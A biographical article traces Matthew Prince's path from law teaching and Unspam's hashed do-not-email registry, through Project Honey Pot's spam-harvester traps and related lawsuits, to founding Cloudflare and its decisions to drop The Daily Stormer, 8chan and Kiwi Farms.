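# Matthew Prince: from Project Honey Pot to Cloudflare CEO

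## Education, law teaching and the do-not-email registry

Matthew Prince (born 1974) is the American co-founder and chief executive of Cloudflare. The company runs a worldwide network that carries traffic for its customers' websites, speeding up their pages and stopping attacks. Prince came to this business from the law, through a small company he started with two friends to fight spam (unsolicited bulk email, usually commercial). Spammers collect many of their email addresses with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. A crawler leaves a trace on a website in the form of an IP address, a number that identifies a machine or connection on the internet but not the person using it.

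### From Trinity College to a failed start-up

Prince attended Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, from 1992 to 1996. Some profiles place him at Trinity College in Dublin, but Groff (2009), in *Matthew Prince ’96*, wrote about him as a graduate for the Connecticut college's alumni magazine. He majored in English literature, also studied computer science and edited the student newspaper. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince* (2025), Prince recalled that he had meant to major in computer science until the introductory course bored him. He stayed involved in computing as a student network administrator and learned how switches and routers direct network traffic.

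After college he turned down offers from Microsoft, Yahoo and Netscape and went to the University of Chicago Law School, where he graduated in 2000. He enjoyed securities law most, particularly the work of taking companies public. He spent the summer of 1999 as an intern at a large San Francisco firm that took six companies public in those few months. After the dot-com crash of March 2000, the firm still had a job for him, but in bankruptcy law.

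Prince instead joined an insurance start-up founded by the brother of Doug Lichtman, one of the school's law professors. It raised about $6 million and spent it in roughly 18 months. Prince calls it "a colossal failure". University of Chicago Law School's *Matthew Prince '00* gives a gentler account, in which he stayed with the company until it was sold. Both may be true, since a failing company can still find a buyer, but Prince says the investors lost their investment. They also asked to hear about the founders' next idea, and Prince says he spent the next eight years trying to get back to that world.

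For a while he tended bar and taught preparation classes for the law school entrance test. In 2003 he began teaching technology law at John Marshall Law School in Chicago, now the University of Illinois Chicago School of Law. The Washington Times (2004) called him an associate professor, but Prince says he was an adjunct, a part-time teacher of the lowest rank.

### Breaking the law at a distance

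Spam interested Prince as a legal puzzle. Before the internet, there were few ways, such as postal fraud, to commit a crime from the other side of the world. Email made it possible on a large scale. People could also do it unknowingly, because an email address doesn't show where its owner lives, and so doesn't show whose law applies.

By 2003, 35 American states regulated spam in different ways, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State laws fail to suppress spam* (2003). Nevada required "ADV" or "ADVERTISEMENT" at the start of the subject line. Arkansas had a separate label for sexually explicit messages, and Delaware allowed spam only to people who had signed up for it. A sender with a million addresses could not tell which state's rules applied to each one.

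Washington State had a partial answer, an online registry where residents could enter their email addresses. It held about 30,000 addresses by July 2003. A listing could be used in court to show that "a spammer should have known", as Paula Selis of the state attorney general's office put it, but the registry did not stop honest advertising. Prince, whom Pew quoted as chief executive of a company named Unspam, considered Washington the only state with any real success in enforcement, though it had won only four cases.

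He also worried that Congress would override state spam laws, and it largely did so with the federal CAN-SPAM Act of December 2003. The act permits commercial email but forbids false sender information and misleading subject lines, and it requires senders to let people opt out. Recipients cannot sue under it. Rutenberg (2011) explained in *Silence of the Spam* that this right belongs to federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers. Ramasastry (2003) pointed out in *Why the New Federal “CAN Spam” Law Probably Won’t Work* that many of the state laws the act would override had let recipients sue spammers themselves.

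In "After CAN-SPAM, How States Can Stay Relevant in the Fight Against Unwanted Messages", an article in John Marshall's journal of computer law, Prince and Patrick Shea discussed what states could still do about spam. Katayama drew on it in *How Much Spam Can CAN-SPAM Can?* to explain that earlier state laws had failed because tracking down spammers cost too much and the statutes' terms were unclear. Any new state law had to do better within the limits Congress had set. States could still punish falsehood and deception in commercial email. They also kept their laws that were not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law, and their laws on fraud and computer crime. Utah and Michigan later used the exception for fraud and computer-crime laws. Their registries covered phone numbers and instant-messaging names as well as email addresses, and the bills described in Michigan Legislature's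 *Child Protection Registry* added computer-crime penalties.

### How Unspam began

Unspam started as a domain name that Prince registered because he liked it. Its first product was disposable email addresses, which users could switch off once unwanted mail began to arrive. The idea for a do-not-email registry came from telephone do-not-call lists. The registry would list addresses to which marketers may not send certain kinds of messages.

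The national Do Not Call list predates the CAN-SPAM Act, although some biographies say the act created the list and that the two together inspired Unspam. In *The Do-Not-Call Registry Model is Not the Answer to Spam*, Balough (2003) traced the telephone list to a 1991 act that permitted a national database, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule published in January 2003, and a separate 2003 act that paid for the list. CAN-SPAM came at the end of that year. For an email version, it called only for an FTC report.

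Accounts differ on when Unspam began. According to Groff, Prince was developing the idea around the time he started teaching in 2003, while the law school's profile places the company's start after he had taught for a time. But Unspam's patent on the registry's central technique, *Method and apparatus for a non-revealing do-not-contact list system*, traces back to a provisional application filed on January 23, 2003. The idea therefore existed by then, though the company may not have. The company was certainly active by July, five months before CAN-SPAM.

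### How the registry works

A do-not-call list can be given to telemarketers as plain phone numbers, because the numbers are already in the directory and each call costs money and ties up a line. But one person with a personal computer can send millions of emails in an hour, so a plain list of working email addresses would help spammers. Prince's patent avoids this by hashing, a calculation that turns each address into a fixed code. The same address always produces the same code, but there is no practical way to reverse the calculation.

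In the children's version, a parent enters an address and receives a message asking for confirmation. If nobody answers in time (24 hours, in one of the patent's examples), the system deletes the entry. Otherwise it hashes the address and keeps the resulting code. A marketer's software then hashes every address on its mailing list the same way, and a computer looks for codes that appear on both lists. Under the patent, this comparison can run on either the marketer's machine or the registry's server.

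Suppose a wine merchant has three customers on its mailing list, and the state's list consists of the codes 9c2, 3ab and e58. (Real codes are far longer.)

| Merchant's address | Code | On the state's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ann@example.com | 41f | No | Merchant may write |
| ben@example.com | 9c2 | Yes | Merchant removes it |
| cara@example.com | d07 | No | Merchant may write |

The merchant never finds out whose addresses 3ab and e58 represent. The registry cannot read 41f and d07, so it does not learn who the merchant's other customers are. The merchant does learn that Ben's address is on the list, a point critics stressed.

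In a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Broiles (1996) had already suggested distributing do-not-email lists in hashed form to address the worry that spammers would steal them. The US patent office nonetheless granted Prince's patent in December 2008.

### The federal rejection

Unspam first hoped for a national registry. About ten companies sent the FTC plans for one, and only Unspam did not ask for confidentiality. Marketers objected that honest firms would obey the registry at great expense while spammers ignored it. The Direct Marketing Association put the cost to the American economy at $12.5 billion a year.

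Prince conceded much of this. He told The Washington Times in April 2004 that a registry would do little to stop dishonest senders but would make them easier to convict. Prosecutors usually had to prove that a message was fraudulent or that the recipient had asked not to get it. With a registry, they would need only to show that the sender had written to a listed address.

In June 2004 the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to advise Congress against creating a do-not-email registry. To prepare its report, *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), the agency interviewed more than 80 people, demanded data from seven internet providers and hired three computer scientists. It considered a list of individual addresses, a list of whole domains, and a scheme in which a third party would forward all marketing email except messages addressed to people on the list. It concluded that none of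 these was enforceable. The FTC expected spammers to use a list of individual addresses as a directory of valid ones, and in its public statement the FTC (2004) warned of a "National Do Spam List". The email system required only the recipient's address to be accurate and did not check who had sent a message. The FTC therefore wanted a way to authenticate senders before anyone built a registry.

Prince's argument is weak here because an easier standard of proof helps only once prosecutors have a suspect, and forged sender information kept them from finding one. The FTC had the better case on spam in general. Its objection is weaker for a distillery or casino that advertises under its own name, and these were the kinds of businesses the state registries had a chance of reaching.

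### Utah and Michigan

The FTC's decision left states free to set up their own registries, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *States mull do not spam lists* (2005) noted. Utah's took effect on July 1, 2005. Michigan's governor signed a reworked registry law even though the FTC had written that it might bring children more pornographic spam, according to Chief Marketer's *New E-Mail Registries Could Hurt E-Zines*. Unspam won the contract in both states. Marketers sent in their lists through a downloaded program and got them back without the registered addresses. Prince told Government Technology that this took less than a minute on average.

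These were much narrower than a general ban on spam. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Utah Child Protection Registry Act Challenge Denied by U.S. District Court* (2007), Utah's act bars senders from sending registered addresses advertisements for goods that minors may not buy, or material harmful to minors. Liability is strict, so a sender who did not know an address was listed can still be fined up to $1,000 a message. This is one solution to Prince's puzzle about unwitting offenders, because the law gives senders a way to check whether an address is listed and holds them responsible whether or not they use it.

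In some respects the laws were also broader than a ban on spam. According to an August 2005 column in Datamation, a single personally typed message could be a felony, and under Michigan's act the recipient's consent was no defense. A gun dealer who answered a request for product listings from a registered address would be committing a crime. Checking a mailing list against the registry cost half a cent per address before each mailing in Utah, and initially seven-tenths of a cent per address in Michigan. At Utah's rate, a weekly newsletter with 10,000 subscribers would pay $2,600 a year. Unspam was paid by both the states, for running the registries, and email publishers, so it had a financial interest in more states passing such laws, and it urged them to do so.

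The most serious complaint was that anyone who submits a list can see which addresses are removed and so learn which ones a child probably reads. Hashing cannot prevent this, because the comparison is meant to reveal the matches. A fee discourages guessing only slightly, since a million guesses at Utah's price would cost $5,000. FTC staff gave Hawaii's legislature the same warning when it considered a similar registry, and mentioned pedophiles as possible users.

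### The lawsuit

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association of pornography producers and distributors, challenged Utah's act in federal court there. It argued that CAN-SPAM overrode the act, and that the act interfered with commerce between states and violated the First Amendment. Prince replied in an Unspam press release that senders could still write to adults and only had to leave out the registered addresses.

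On March 23, 2007, Judge Dale Kimball refused to suspend Utah's registry law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Shurtleff*. Montan (2007), in *Utah Spam Registry Law Is Not Preempted, Unconstitutional*, reported that the act had survived on all three points. The reasoning on the first two drew criticism. Kimball held that the act fell under CAN-SPAM's exception for computer-crime laws, and that Congress had authorized the states to regulate commercial email by making such exceptions. Ackerman, in *When Congress Giveth, is the Dormant Commerce Clause Taken Away?*, found this contradictory because the act had to be about email to be covered by that authorization, but not specifically about email to fit the exception. Eric Goldman, whose law blog carried the analysis, added that on this reading a state could keep any anti-spam law it liked by attaching criminal penalties.

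The parties reached an agreement without a higher court settling the matter, and Judge Clark Waddoups dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the coalition cannot bring the same claims again. More than 340,000 Utahns had signed up by then, according to Legal Newsline's *Challenge to Utah pornography law dismissed*. Michigan's list had held 2,982 addresses in August 2005.

The coalition was suing Mark Shurtleff, Utah's attorney general, though the law school's profile describes Unspam as the target. Unspam joined the Justice Department in filing arguments on the state's side. Prince was sure of the legal ground, and told the school that an entrepreneur benefits from knowing which legal threats are baseless.

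Unspam survived and made a profit, but Prince says it was never going to be a very big business. In 2025 he recalled that "a couple of other states" besides Utah and Michigan had set up registries, though Groff named only those two in 2009. Senders who hid their identity remained out of reach. Unspam pursued them with a side project that used trap addresses, which belong to no one and exist only to show who collects them and who writes to them.

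## Project Honey Pot and how it traced spammers

Project Honey Pot was a side project that grew out of a conference talk. Paul Graham, who later co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, ran an anti-spam conference at MIT and invited Prince to speak about writing laws that would put spammers in jail. The talk went well, so Graham asked him to give it again. Prince told Stratechery that a lawyer could not give the same talk twice to a room of technologists. He asked Lee Holloway, an engineer whom Unspam had hired straight out of college to work on its core technology, whether they could build a system to track how spammers steal email addresses.

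The system began collecting data in October 2004. Prince recalls that the talk about it was very popular and that over 100,000 people signed up in the next few years. An April 2007 Washington Post article, quoted in Slashdot's *Major Anti-Spam Lawsuit To Be Filed In VA*, put the number of users at about 20,000. Prince's figure may be right for a later date.

### A new address for every visitor

Anti-spam services had been planting trap addresses on web pages for years. Any message to such an address is spam, because nobody has ever used it to sign up for anything. But an ordinary trap shows only which machine sent the message, and spammers mostly send through bots, which are other people's computers taken over by a virus. Project Honey Pot also records how the spammer got the address.

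A volunteer with a website installs a page called a honey pot. According to Project Honey Pot's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the page contains a legal disclaimer and an email address, and the project varies the contents so that harvesters (crawlers that collect email addresses from web pages) cannot easily recognize it. The address is in the page's code, where crawlers can find it but human visitors do not see it. Each time a visitor requests the page, the project's central server creates a new address and logs it with the visitor's IP address and the time. If a message arrives at that address a month later, the project can look up the one visit that received it.

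Volunteers could also lend the project part of their domain name. The owner of example.com, for instance, could create a subdomain such as server01.example.com and point its mail exchange (MX) record, which specifies the server that accepts mail for a domain, at the project's servers. Spam sent to trap addresses at that subdomain never reached the volunteer's own machines. The donated subdomains made the traps look like addresses at many unrelated organizations. If every trap address had ended in the project's own domain, a harvester could have skipped them with a simple filter. To spread the traps widely, the project accepted at most five subdomains from each donor.

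### The billionth message

Project Honey Pot's *1 Billion Spammers Served* (2009) describes how the project traced its billionth message, a scam posing as the US Internal Revenue Service that arrived on December 9, 2009. The message came from a hijacked computer in India, whose owner probably knew nothing about it. An ordinary trap would have identified only that computer, but the project's log also showed that a harvesting machine at a different IP address had collected the trap address two years earlier, on November 4, 2007. Other addresses and messages linked that harvester to a further 53,022,293 pieces of spam, about 5% of everything the project had received.

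The project also estimated that spammers had sent 125 trillion messages since 2004. It assumed that for every message it trapped, another 125,000 went to real people, and multiplied that figure by the 1 billion messages it had trapped. It did not explain where the 125,000 came from, and a multiplier of 12,500 would have cut the estimate to 12.5 trillion.

A fixed multiplier is also hard to defend because the project grew so much over the period. It started with a few thousand traps and was monitoring more than 41 million by August 2009, according to Dark Reading's *Project Honey Pot Files Lawsuit Against Spammers* (2009). By the project's own account, it saw less than 20% of active bots on a given day in 2006 and more than 80% in 2009. As it caught a larger share of the world's spam, the number of unseen messages for each trapped one should have fallen.

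### From harvest to first spam

The project was still running in 2026. As of April 22, Project Honey Pot (2026) reported 527,456,245 traps, 913,636 harvesters and about 109 million servers that send spam. On average, an address received its first spam 19.5 days after it was harvested, though the wait ranged from one second to more than three years.

The average time between harvesting an address and first spamming it fell from almost 50 days in 2004 to under 22 in 2009. The project attributed most of the drop to fraud. People who sell pills or fake degrees spend about a month gathering addresses and then write to them repeatedly, while fraudsters tend to use an address almost at once and discard it. Some of the drop may come from how the project counted. If it grouped the figures by year of harvest, its December 2009 report would have left out addresses harvested that year but first spammed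 after the report, which would lower the 2009 average.

There are about 119 spam servers for each harvester, which made harvesters look like the better target. Harvesters also seemed easier to trace. A spammer can split a mailing among a million bots that each send one message, but crawling is harder to divide because machines without central control would keep fetching the same popular pages. The project therefore expected harvesting machines to be more permanent and closer to the spammer's real location.

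### How close harvesters are to spammers

This idea goes back to *Understanding How Spammers Steal Your E-Mail Address* (2005), a paper Prince and Holloway wrote with Benjamin Dahl, Arthur Keller and Eric Langheinrich for the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam. Using the project's first six months of data, they matched the crawlers that visited honey pots with the spam that followed. They found that spammers took less trouble to hide when harvesting addresses than when sending spam, which suggested that the harvester's IP address was a better clue to the spammer than the sending machine's.

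In *Spamology*, Shue, Gupta and colleagues tried the same method on their own web pages at Indiana University. Over 147 days from September 2008, they gave out 22,150 unique addresses to visitors from 1,546 IP addresses. Few of these visitors led to spam. The paper's table lists 60, but the 3.23% given in its text implies 50. The same machine harvested the address and sent the spam in only four cases, so a trap that recorded only senders would have missed nearly all the harvesters.

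This is good independent support for the project's method, but weaker evidence of who was behind the machines. Shue and colleagues believed that the two busiest spamming domains were crawling and sending from their own computers, but one of them, hinet.net, belongs to a large Taiwanese internet provider, so the computers could have been any customer's. They also found that the harvesters came from 14 networks that no other visitor used, and proposed that websites block such networks. Project Honey Pot already had a service for blocking individual machines, http:BL, which let a web server look up a visitor's IP address and turn away known harvesters.

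Xu, Kliger and colleagues (2013), in *Revealing Social Networks of Spammers Through Spectral Clustering*, looked for groups of harvesters that worked together. Theirs was an outside analysis of the project's records, which Prince, Holloway and Langheinrich supplied. The researchers treated two harvesters as similar if spam to the addresses they had collected came through the same servers. They then used a computer to divide the harvesters into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

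To check the result, the researchers used email subject lines to identify harvesters linked mainly to phishing (messages that pose as a bank or similar body to steal personal details). Phishers mostly fell into groups with other phishers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the match scored 0.87 for October 2006 and between 0.65 and 0.82 in four other months. When the researchers grouped harvesters by the timing of their spam instead, they found ten whose activity rose and fell together almost hour by hour. All ten had IP addresses belonging to McColo, an internet provider notorious for serving spammers.

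The McColo case is strong evidence that harvester records can reveal a real organization. The links through shared servers are weaker evidence, because a spammer who bought address lists from several unrelated harvesters would produce them too. Xu and colleagues warned that a harvester might work for several spammers, and a spammer might use several harvesters.

Stringhini, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2014), in *The Harvester, the Botmaster, and the Spammer*, found signs of a trade in lists of email addresses. Between December 2012 and May 2013 they received 2,197 messages at 613 trap addresses. They grouped the messages into campaigns by features such as subject lines and advertised websites, and identified the sending software from small differences in how each program talks to a mail server. Several spammers appeared to use addresses from the same harvester, which suggests the harvester sold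 them. For each of two other harvesters, only one spammer used the addresses, and may have collected them personally. The median wait between harvesting and the first spam ranged from 5 days for some harvesters to 548 for another, and the researchers took the long waits as a further sign of resale.

The study had a small sample and could show only correlations. It still weakens the 2005 claim, because tracing may stop at a supplier with several customers.

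The study also shows how little an IP address reveals about a person. Judging by networks and software, the researchers traced 75 harvesting IP addresses to nine harvesters. One harvester used 56 addresses on a German home broadband network, where customers get a new address every 24 hours. Another worked through Google's network, apparently using the search engine to hide or to speed up the harvesting. Project Honey Pot's 913,636 "harvesters" are also IP addresses, and the number of people behind them is probably far smaller. Any of the machines may also have been hijacked, in which case its address leads to another victim rather than the harvester.

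### Suing the harvesters

From the start, Prince wanted the traps to produce evidence for court. The CAN-SPAM Act lets a court triple the damages if a spammer used harvested addresses, but plaintiffs could rarely prove where an address had come from. The project's logs recorded this information. Prince thought Unspam might qualify as an email provider and so be able to sue under the act.

On April 26, 2007, the project sued unknown "John Does" in federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, for more than $1 billion. Project Honey Pot (2007) called it the largest anti-spam lawsuit ever and believed it was the first major American case to bring a claim for harvesting email addresses. Its lawyer was Jon Praed, who had represented AOL and Verizon against spammers. By then the project had data on 2.5 million IP addresses used to send spam but only about 15,000 used to harvest email addresses, according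 to CIO's *E-mail Harvesters Hit with $US1b Antispam Lawsuit*.

JURIST's *‘Spambot’ creators facing federal lawsuit in Virginia* (2007) reported that the project had not been able to connect those addresses to people. Praed planned to ask the court to make internet providers name the customers behind some of the addresses, starting with the biggest operators. John Levine, who chaired an anti-spam research group, told CIO that the evidence would probably stand up in court and that going after the few people who harvested email addresses was a good tactic.

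In August 2009 the project filed another suit against unknown defendants, this time over bank fraud. Praed told Dark Reading that the suit would let banks and victims pool their information, in the hope that patterns would point to the culprits.

Little seems to have come of these cases. Balasubramani, in *Is SOPA’s “Follow the Money” Meme Infecting Anti-Spam Litigation?* (2012), wrote that the project had filed and then voluntarily dropped a couple of suits in Virginia without any visible activity in the court record. Balasubramani allowed that there might have been private settlements. (SOPA was an anti-piracy bill in Congress that would have cut off payments to offending websites.)

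In 2011, Unspam and a Virginia man sued two Russians and six foreign banks. The man had paid a website called Canadian Pharmacy for prescription drugs that never came. His bank refunded him, but he said that large amounts of spam followed. The plaintiffs believed the Russians were behind the site, and said the banks handled most card payments for a company serving such pharmacies. They had identified the Russians through blogs, internet searches, telephone numbers and transaction records. The trap data had shown the scale of the spam but had not supplied these names.

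The case ended before a court considered whether the banks had done anything wrong. The plaintiffs dropped one of the Russians, who turned out not to be involved, and did not serve papers on the other in time. They also dropped two of the banks, and the trial court dismissed the remaining four for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court agreed in May 2013. Judge Niemeyer (2013), in *Unspam Technologies v. Chernuk*, wrote that none of the four had aimed its business at Virginia, and that only speculation tied them to the man's purchase. Even if one of them had handled his payment, passing a charge into the Visa network from abroad would not have been enough to establish jurisdiction.

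The suit failed partly because of the distance between offender and victim, which had first interested Prince in spam. It might have struggled even in a court with jurisdiction. Balasubramani pointed out in the earlier article that the complaint described none of the particular harms an internet provider must show to sue under CAN-SPAM, and that the banks had neither sent the spam nor advertised through it.

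Goldman objected to the strategy itself in comments published with Balasubramani (2013) in *Crazy SOPA-Like Attempt to Hold International Banks Liable for Pharmacy Spam Fails*. Goldman argued that making companies answer for their customers' crimes forces them to decide which customers are breaking the law, and that a customer they wrongly cut off gets no due process.

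## Founding Cloudflare and taking it public

When Unspam sued the foreign banks in 2011, Prince was already running Cloudflare, which grew out of his two years at Harvard Business School. Prince told Stratechery that he went there to escape the family business. His father owned a group of chain restaurants and wanted him to take them over, and a business degree gave him a respectable reason to delay. He applied to eight schools on the night the applications were due, and seven turned him down.

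Prince studied at Harvard from 2007 to 2009. University of Chicago Law School describes this period as a sabbatical from Unspam, though he kept answering the company's phone from his dormitory. He said on The Decibel Podcast that he had gone bankrupt on paper in 2008, around the time he met his future co-founder Michelle Zatlyn, and that "Cloudflare had to work."

### The three founders

Prince had started Unspam with two friends, and they "fought like crazy". At Harvard he looked for a partner unlike himself. Zatlyn, a classmate, was organized, which he was not, and had trained in Six Sigma, a method for removing errors from business processes. She had also worked at Google, Toshiba and several internet start-ups. In *HBS Business Plan Finalists*, a 2009 Q&A in the school's newspaper, The Harbus, the founders credited the business model to her knowledge of online marketing.

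Lee Holloway, who had built Project Honey Pot with Prince, was still doing technical work at Unspam and had offers from Google and Facebook. He called Prince to say he was thinking of leaving, and Prince asked for time to find him something better. Holloway then built Cloudflare's first prototype in his spare time. In their 2009 answers, the founders also listed a fourth team member, Eric Langheinrich, another engineer from Unspam, whom later accounts of the founding usually leave out.

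Holloway's main contribution was designing the network. *A Letter from Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn* (2019) calls him "the genius who architected our platform". Prince recalls that when the company was eight people above a nail salon in Palo Alto, the team argued over whether to buy specialized machines for each task. He and Holloway wanted cheap standard servers, with clever software to share out the work. They won, and any Cloudflare server could then run any of the company's services. Holloway stepped down in 2015 with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys brain cells and changes the personality.

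### Where the idea came from

Prince has told two main stories about Cloudflare's origin. In a 2016 BBC interview, *The firm that protects both banks and the Eurovision Song contest*, he said the US Department of Homeland Security phoned him unexpectedly while he was at Harvard and asked to buy Project Honey Pot's data. He multiplied the project's running costs by ten and asked for $20,000. The check came quickly. When he told Zatlyn, she answered that "if they'll pay for it, other people will pay for it".

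In the version Prince gave Stratechery in 2025, the idea for Cloudflare came at an Ethiopian restaurant in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Zatlyn could not understand why volunteers joined Project Honey Pot when they got only recognition in return. Prince, frustrated, said that someday the volunteers would want the project to stop the attackers. Zatlyn said that was the business to build. Prince called Holloway that night and talked him through the plan for half an hour. Holloway was silent for so long that Prince thought the line had dropped, and then said it would work.

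The two accounts from 2009 are plainer and don't mention Homeland Security or the restaurant. In the Harbus, the founders said they had spent a semester looking for the best use of Project Honey Pot's data, which went to law enforcement but rarely protected anyone's website. They discussed several businesses on a school trip to Silicon Valley before settling on the idea for Cloudflare. Groff, whose profile appeared that fall, wrote only that Prince had used the data for a new venture while at Harvard and that he and Zatlyn had entered the school's business plan contest "on a whim".

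In all these versions, the data came from Project Honey Pot, and Prince and Zatlyn developed the company at Harvard. The founders' 2009 answers also support the substance of the restaurant story, because they describe the same move from tracking attackers to stopping them. Homeland Security may well have called, but it is less clear that the call started Cloudflare. The Next Web's *CloudFlare* (2011) dated it to 2007, while the BBC's chronology puts it in 2009. Teams entered the contest in January 2009, so a call that year would have come very late to inspire the plan. The idea raised in the call was also to sell data, whereas Cloudflare sold protection.

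Cloudflare's official history differs on one point from Prince's restaurant story, in which he predicted that Project Honey Pot's users would ask for the attackers to be stopped. In the official history, users had already asked for this repeatedly.

The plan's first title was "Project Web Wall". A friend of Prince's described the idea as a firewall (a barrier against unwanted traffic) in the cloud, which gave the company its name. Tom Eisenmann, a Harvard professor, supervised the plan as an independent study, and it won the for-profit track of the contest in April 2009. The prize was $25,000 in cash and $25,000 in accounting and legal services, according to Harvard Gazette's *HBS teams share dreams for success* (2009). Some biographies wrongly report $50,000 in cash.

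The founders had estimated that building the network would cost $2 million to $4 million. In November 2009, the investment firms Venrock and Pelion put in $2.05 million, according to Levinson's *HBS-founded CloudFlare is Sky High*. Prince recalls that after the founders' pitch, Ray Rothrock of Venrock asked only what they would do about the death threats.

### How one page request travels

Cloudflare's basic service is a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests from a website's visitors and controls which ones reach the website's own server. If a woman in Paris opens a page on the website of a shop whose server is in Chicago, her request goes to Cloudflare first.

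1. Her browser looks up the shop's domain name to find an IP address. The shop's owner has set the domain to lead to Cloudflare, so the browser gets one of Cloudflare's addresses.
2. The request goes to a Cloudflare data center, usually one near her.
3. Cloudflare checks the request for signs of an attack, such as bad behavior by the same machine on other sites. If it looks like an attack, Cloudflare drops it, and it never reaches Chicago.
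4. If the request is harmless and Cloudflare has a stored copy of what she wants, such as a photograph, it sends her the copy.
5. Otherwise Cloudflare fetches the material from the shop's server and passes it to her. It may keep a copy for the next visitor.

This arrangement helps most against a DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack, which floods a site with traffic from many machines until it fails. The traffic hits Cloudflare's large network instead of the shop's single server. *CloudFlare thwarts hackers on the cheap* (Mangalindan and Ziegler, 2014) describes a teenager's website that stayed up when attackers hit it with 400 gigabits of data per second.

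The stored copies also made websites faster, which the founders had not planned. Investors had worried that an extra stop would slow pages down, so the team aimed only to avoid a delay. When Cloudflare opened a private test to Project Honey Pot members in June 2010, users reported that their pages loaded about 30% faster.

This position let Cloudflare change pages as well as deliver them. One early feature detected email addresses in a page and replaced them with code so that harvesters could not collect them, whereas Project Honey Pot's traps could only record a harvester's visit. Prince told the Next Web that the process took 5 to 10 milliseconds.

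### Why small sites paid nothing

From the start, the founders planned to protect small websites for free, beginning with those that had fewer than 5,000 visitors a month. Cloudflare saw more traffic with each new site, and what it learned from an attack on one customer helped it protect the others. For example, data from an attack on a teenager's site helped it block similar attacks on large financial institutions.

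Cloudflare could learn from attacks on any customer, respectable or not. In 2012, more than 150 Turkish escort websites joined within two weeks because a conservative group was attacking them. The next year, someone attacked the Eurovision Song Contest's site. Prince told the BBC that the attackers were using the same resources, if they were not the same people. Cloudflare already knew how to stop them because it had defended the escort sites.

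Cloudflare's free service was also a way to win paying customers. Prince said he was following the ideas of Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor whose course he and Zatlyn had taken. In Christensen's theory of disruption, a newcomer starts with a cheap, limited product for customers whom established companies neglect, then improves it until it can win those companies' best customers. In 2011 Prince told Levinson that Akamai, the established company in the field, cost $20,000 a month to set up, while Cloudflare's most expensive plan was $20 a month.

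Stratechery's interviewer asked whether Prince had added the link to Christensen in hindsight. The founders' contest answers suggest he had not. They did not name Christensen in those answers, but they already planned to build credibility with "underserved clients" before approaching large companies.

In 2009, Prince and Zatlyn expected free customers to bring in money through affiliate marketing, in which a site earns commission for sending buyers to another business. The company came to depend on subscriptions instead, so their 2019 claim that they had never changed course is not entirely accurate. Subscriptions had a fixed price, so a customer under heavy attack did not pay more, and Cloudflare could serve free customers from wherever it had spare capacity.

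### Growth after the launch

Cloudflare launched publicly on September 27, 2010, at a start-up conference in San Francisco. It described its size at the time as "thousands of websites". It had five data centers at launch and 12 by June 2011. In 2012 it served about 679 billion page views. By 2016 it had four million customers, of whom 4 to 5% paid, and by August 2019 more than 19 million "Internet properties" used it, including 10% of the million most popular.

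Many of Cloudflare's later products began as solutions to its own problems. The company started registering domain names after attackers nearly took over cloudflare.com through an outside registrar. Its service for running customers' programs began as a safe place for its own engineers to build things.

### Should a carrier judge what it carries?

Almost anyone could use the free plan, including extremists. This raised the question of whether a company that carries a site should judge its content or stay neutral. In 2016 Prince said Cloudflare had to obey the law but should go no further. "We can't mess with what is flowing through the pipes," he told the BBC.

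His argument depended on the difference between a hosting company and a reverse proxy like Cloudflare. A hosting company stores a website, so it can take the site offline by deleting it. If Cloudflare drops a site, the content still exists, but the site loads more slowly and is easier to attack. Prince admitted in 2017 that this distinction was becoming less meaningful, because attacks had grown so large that a controversial site could hardly stay online without a network like Cloudflare's.

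He made that admission while explaining his first exception. In August 2017 he dropped The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website. Prince's public reason, in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, was that the people behind the site had claimed Cloudflare secretly supported them. He was blunter in an email to his staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), calling those people "assholes" and writing that "I'd had enough".

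Prince thought the decision was dangerous. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to get out of the way so that they could knock the site offline, and by dropping the site, Cloudflare let them decide what people could read. He argued for due process, meaning that people should be able to know a system's rules before they take part in it. According to Fortune (2017), he called his own decision "arbitrary" and acknowledged that he had too much power over what stayed online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, agreed that the decision was dangerous. It warned that others would soon use the same tactic against people it supported, and that customers rejected by companies like Cloudflare have few alternatives.

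The second exception was 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum. In August 2019 a gunman carried out a mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a statement on the forum. Suspects in two earlier attacks, in New Zealand and California, had also used it. Prince stopped Cloudflare's service to 8chan that weekend. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, he offered something closer to a rule, that Cloudflare would drop platforms that were "lawless by design" and had directly inspired tragic events. This was a better reason than a personal insult, but 8chan's owners could not have known the rule beforehand, so it failed Prince's own test of due process.

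Critics on the other side thought that such companies should act without waiting for an emergency. One told Fortune (2019) that any mainstream company helping to spread this content had "full responsibility" to remove it from its systems. Prince doubted that removal would achieve much. The Daily Stormer had quickly returned through a competitor and boasted of having more readers than ever. He wrote that dropping 8chan had solved Cloudflare's problem but not the internet's.

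The hardest case was Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organizing harassment. In August 2022 someone impersonated Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian streamer and critic of anti-transgender laws, in an email threatening a mass shooting, and armed police came to her home. Sorrenti began campaigning for Cloudflare to drop the forum. On August 31 Prince and Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of public policy, defended providing security to everyone and compared the company to a fire department, which puts out fires no matter who lives in the house. Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms.

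In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince attributed the reversal to threats that had escalated within 48 hours into an immediate danger to human life. Cloudflare had alerted the police in several places, but he said the threats were escalating faster than the police were acting. He denied that the campaign had directly caused the decision, though he wrote that it had made the forum's users more aggressive. He added that waiting for legal process would have been appropriate with The Daily Stormer and 8chan, although in 2019 he had called dropping 8chan "the right thing to do".

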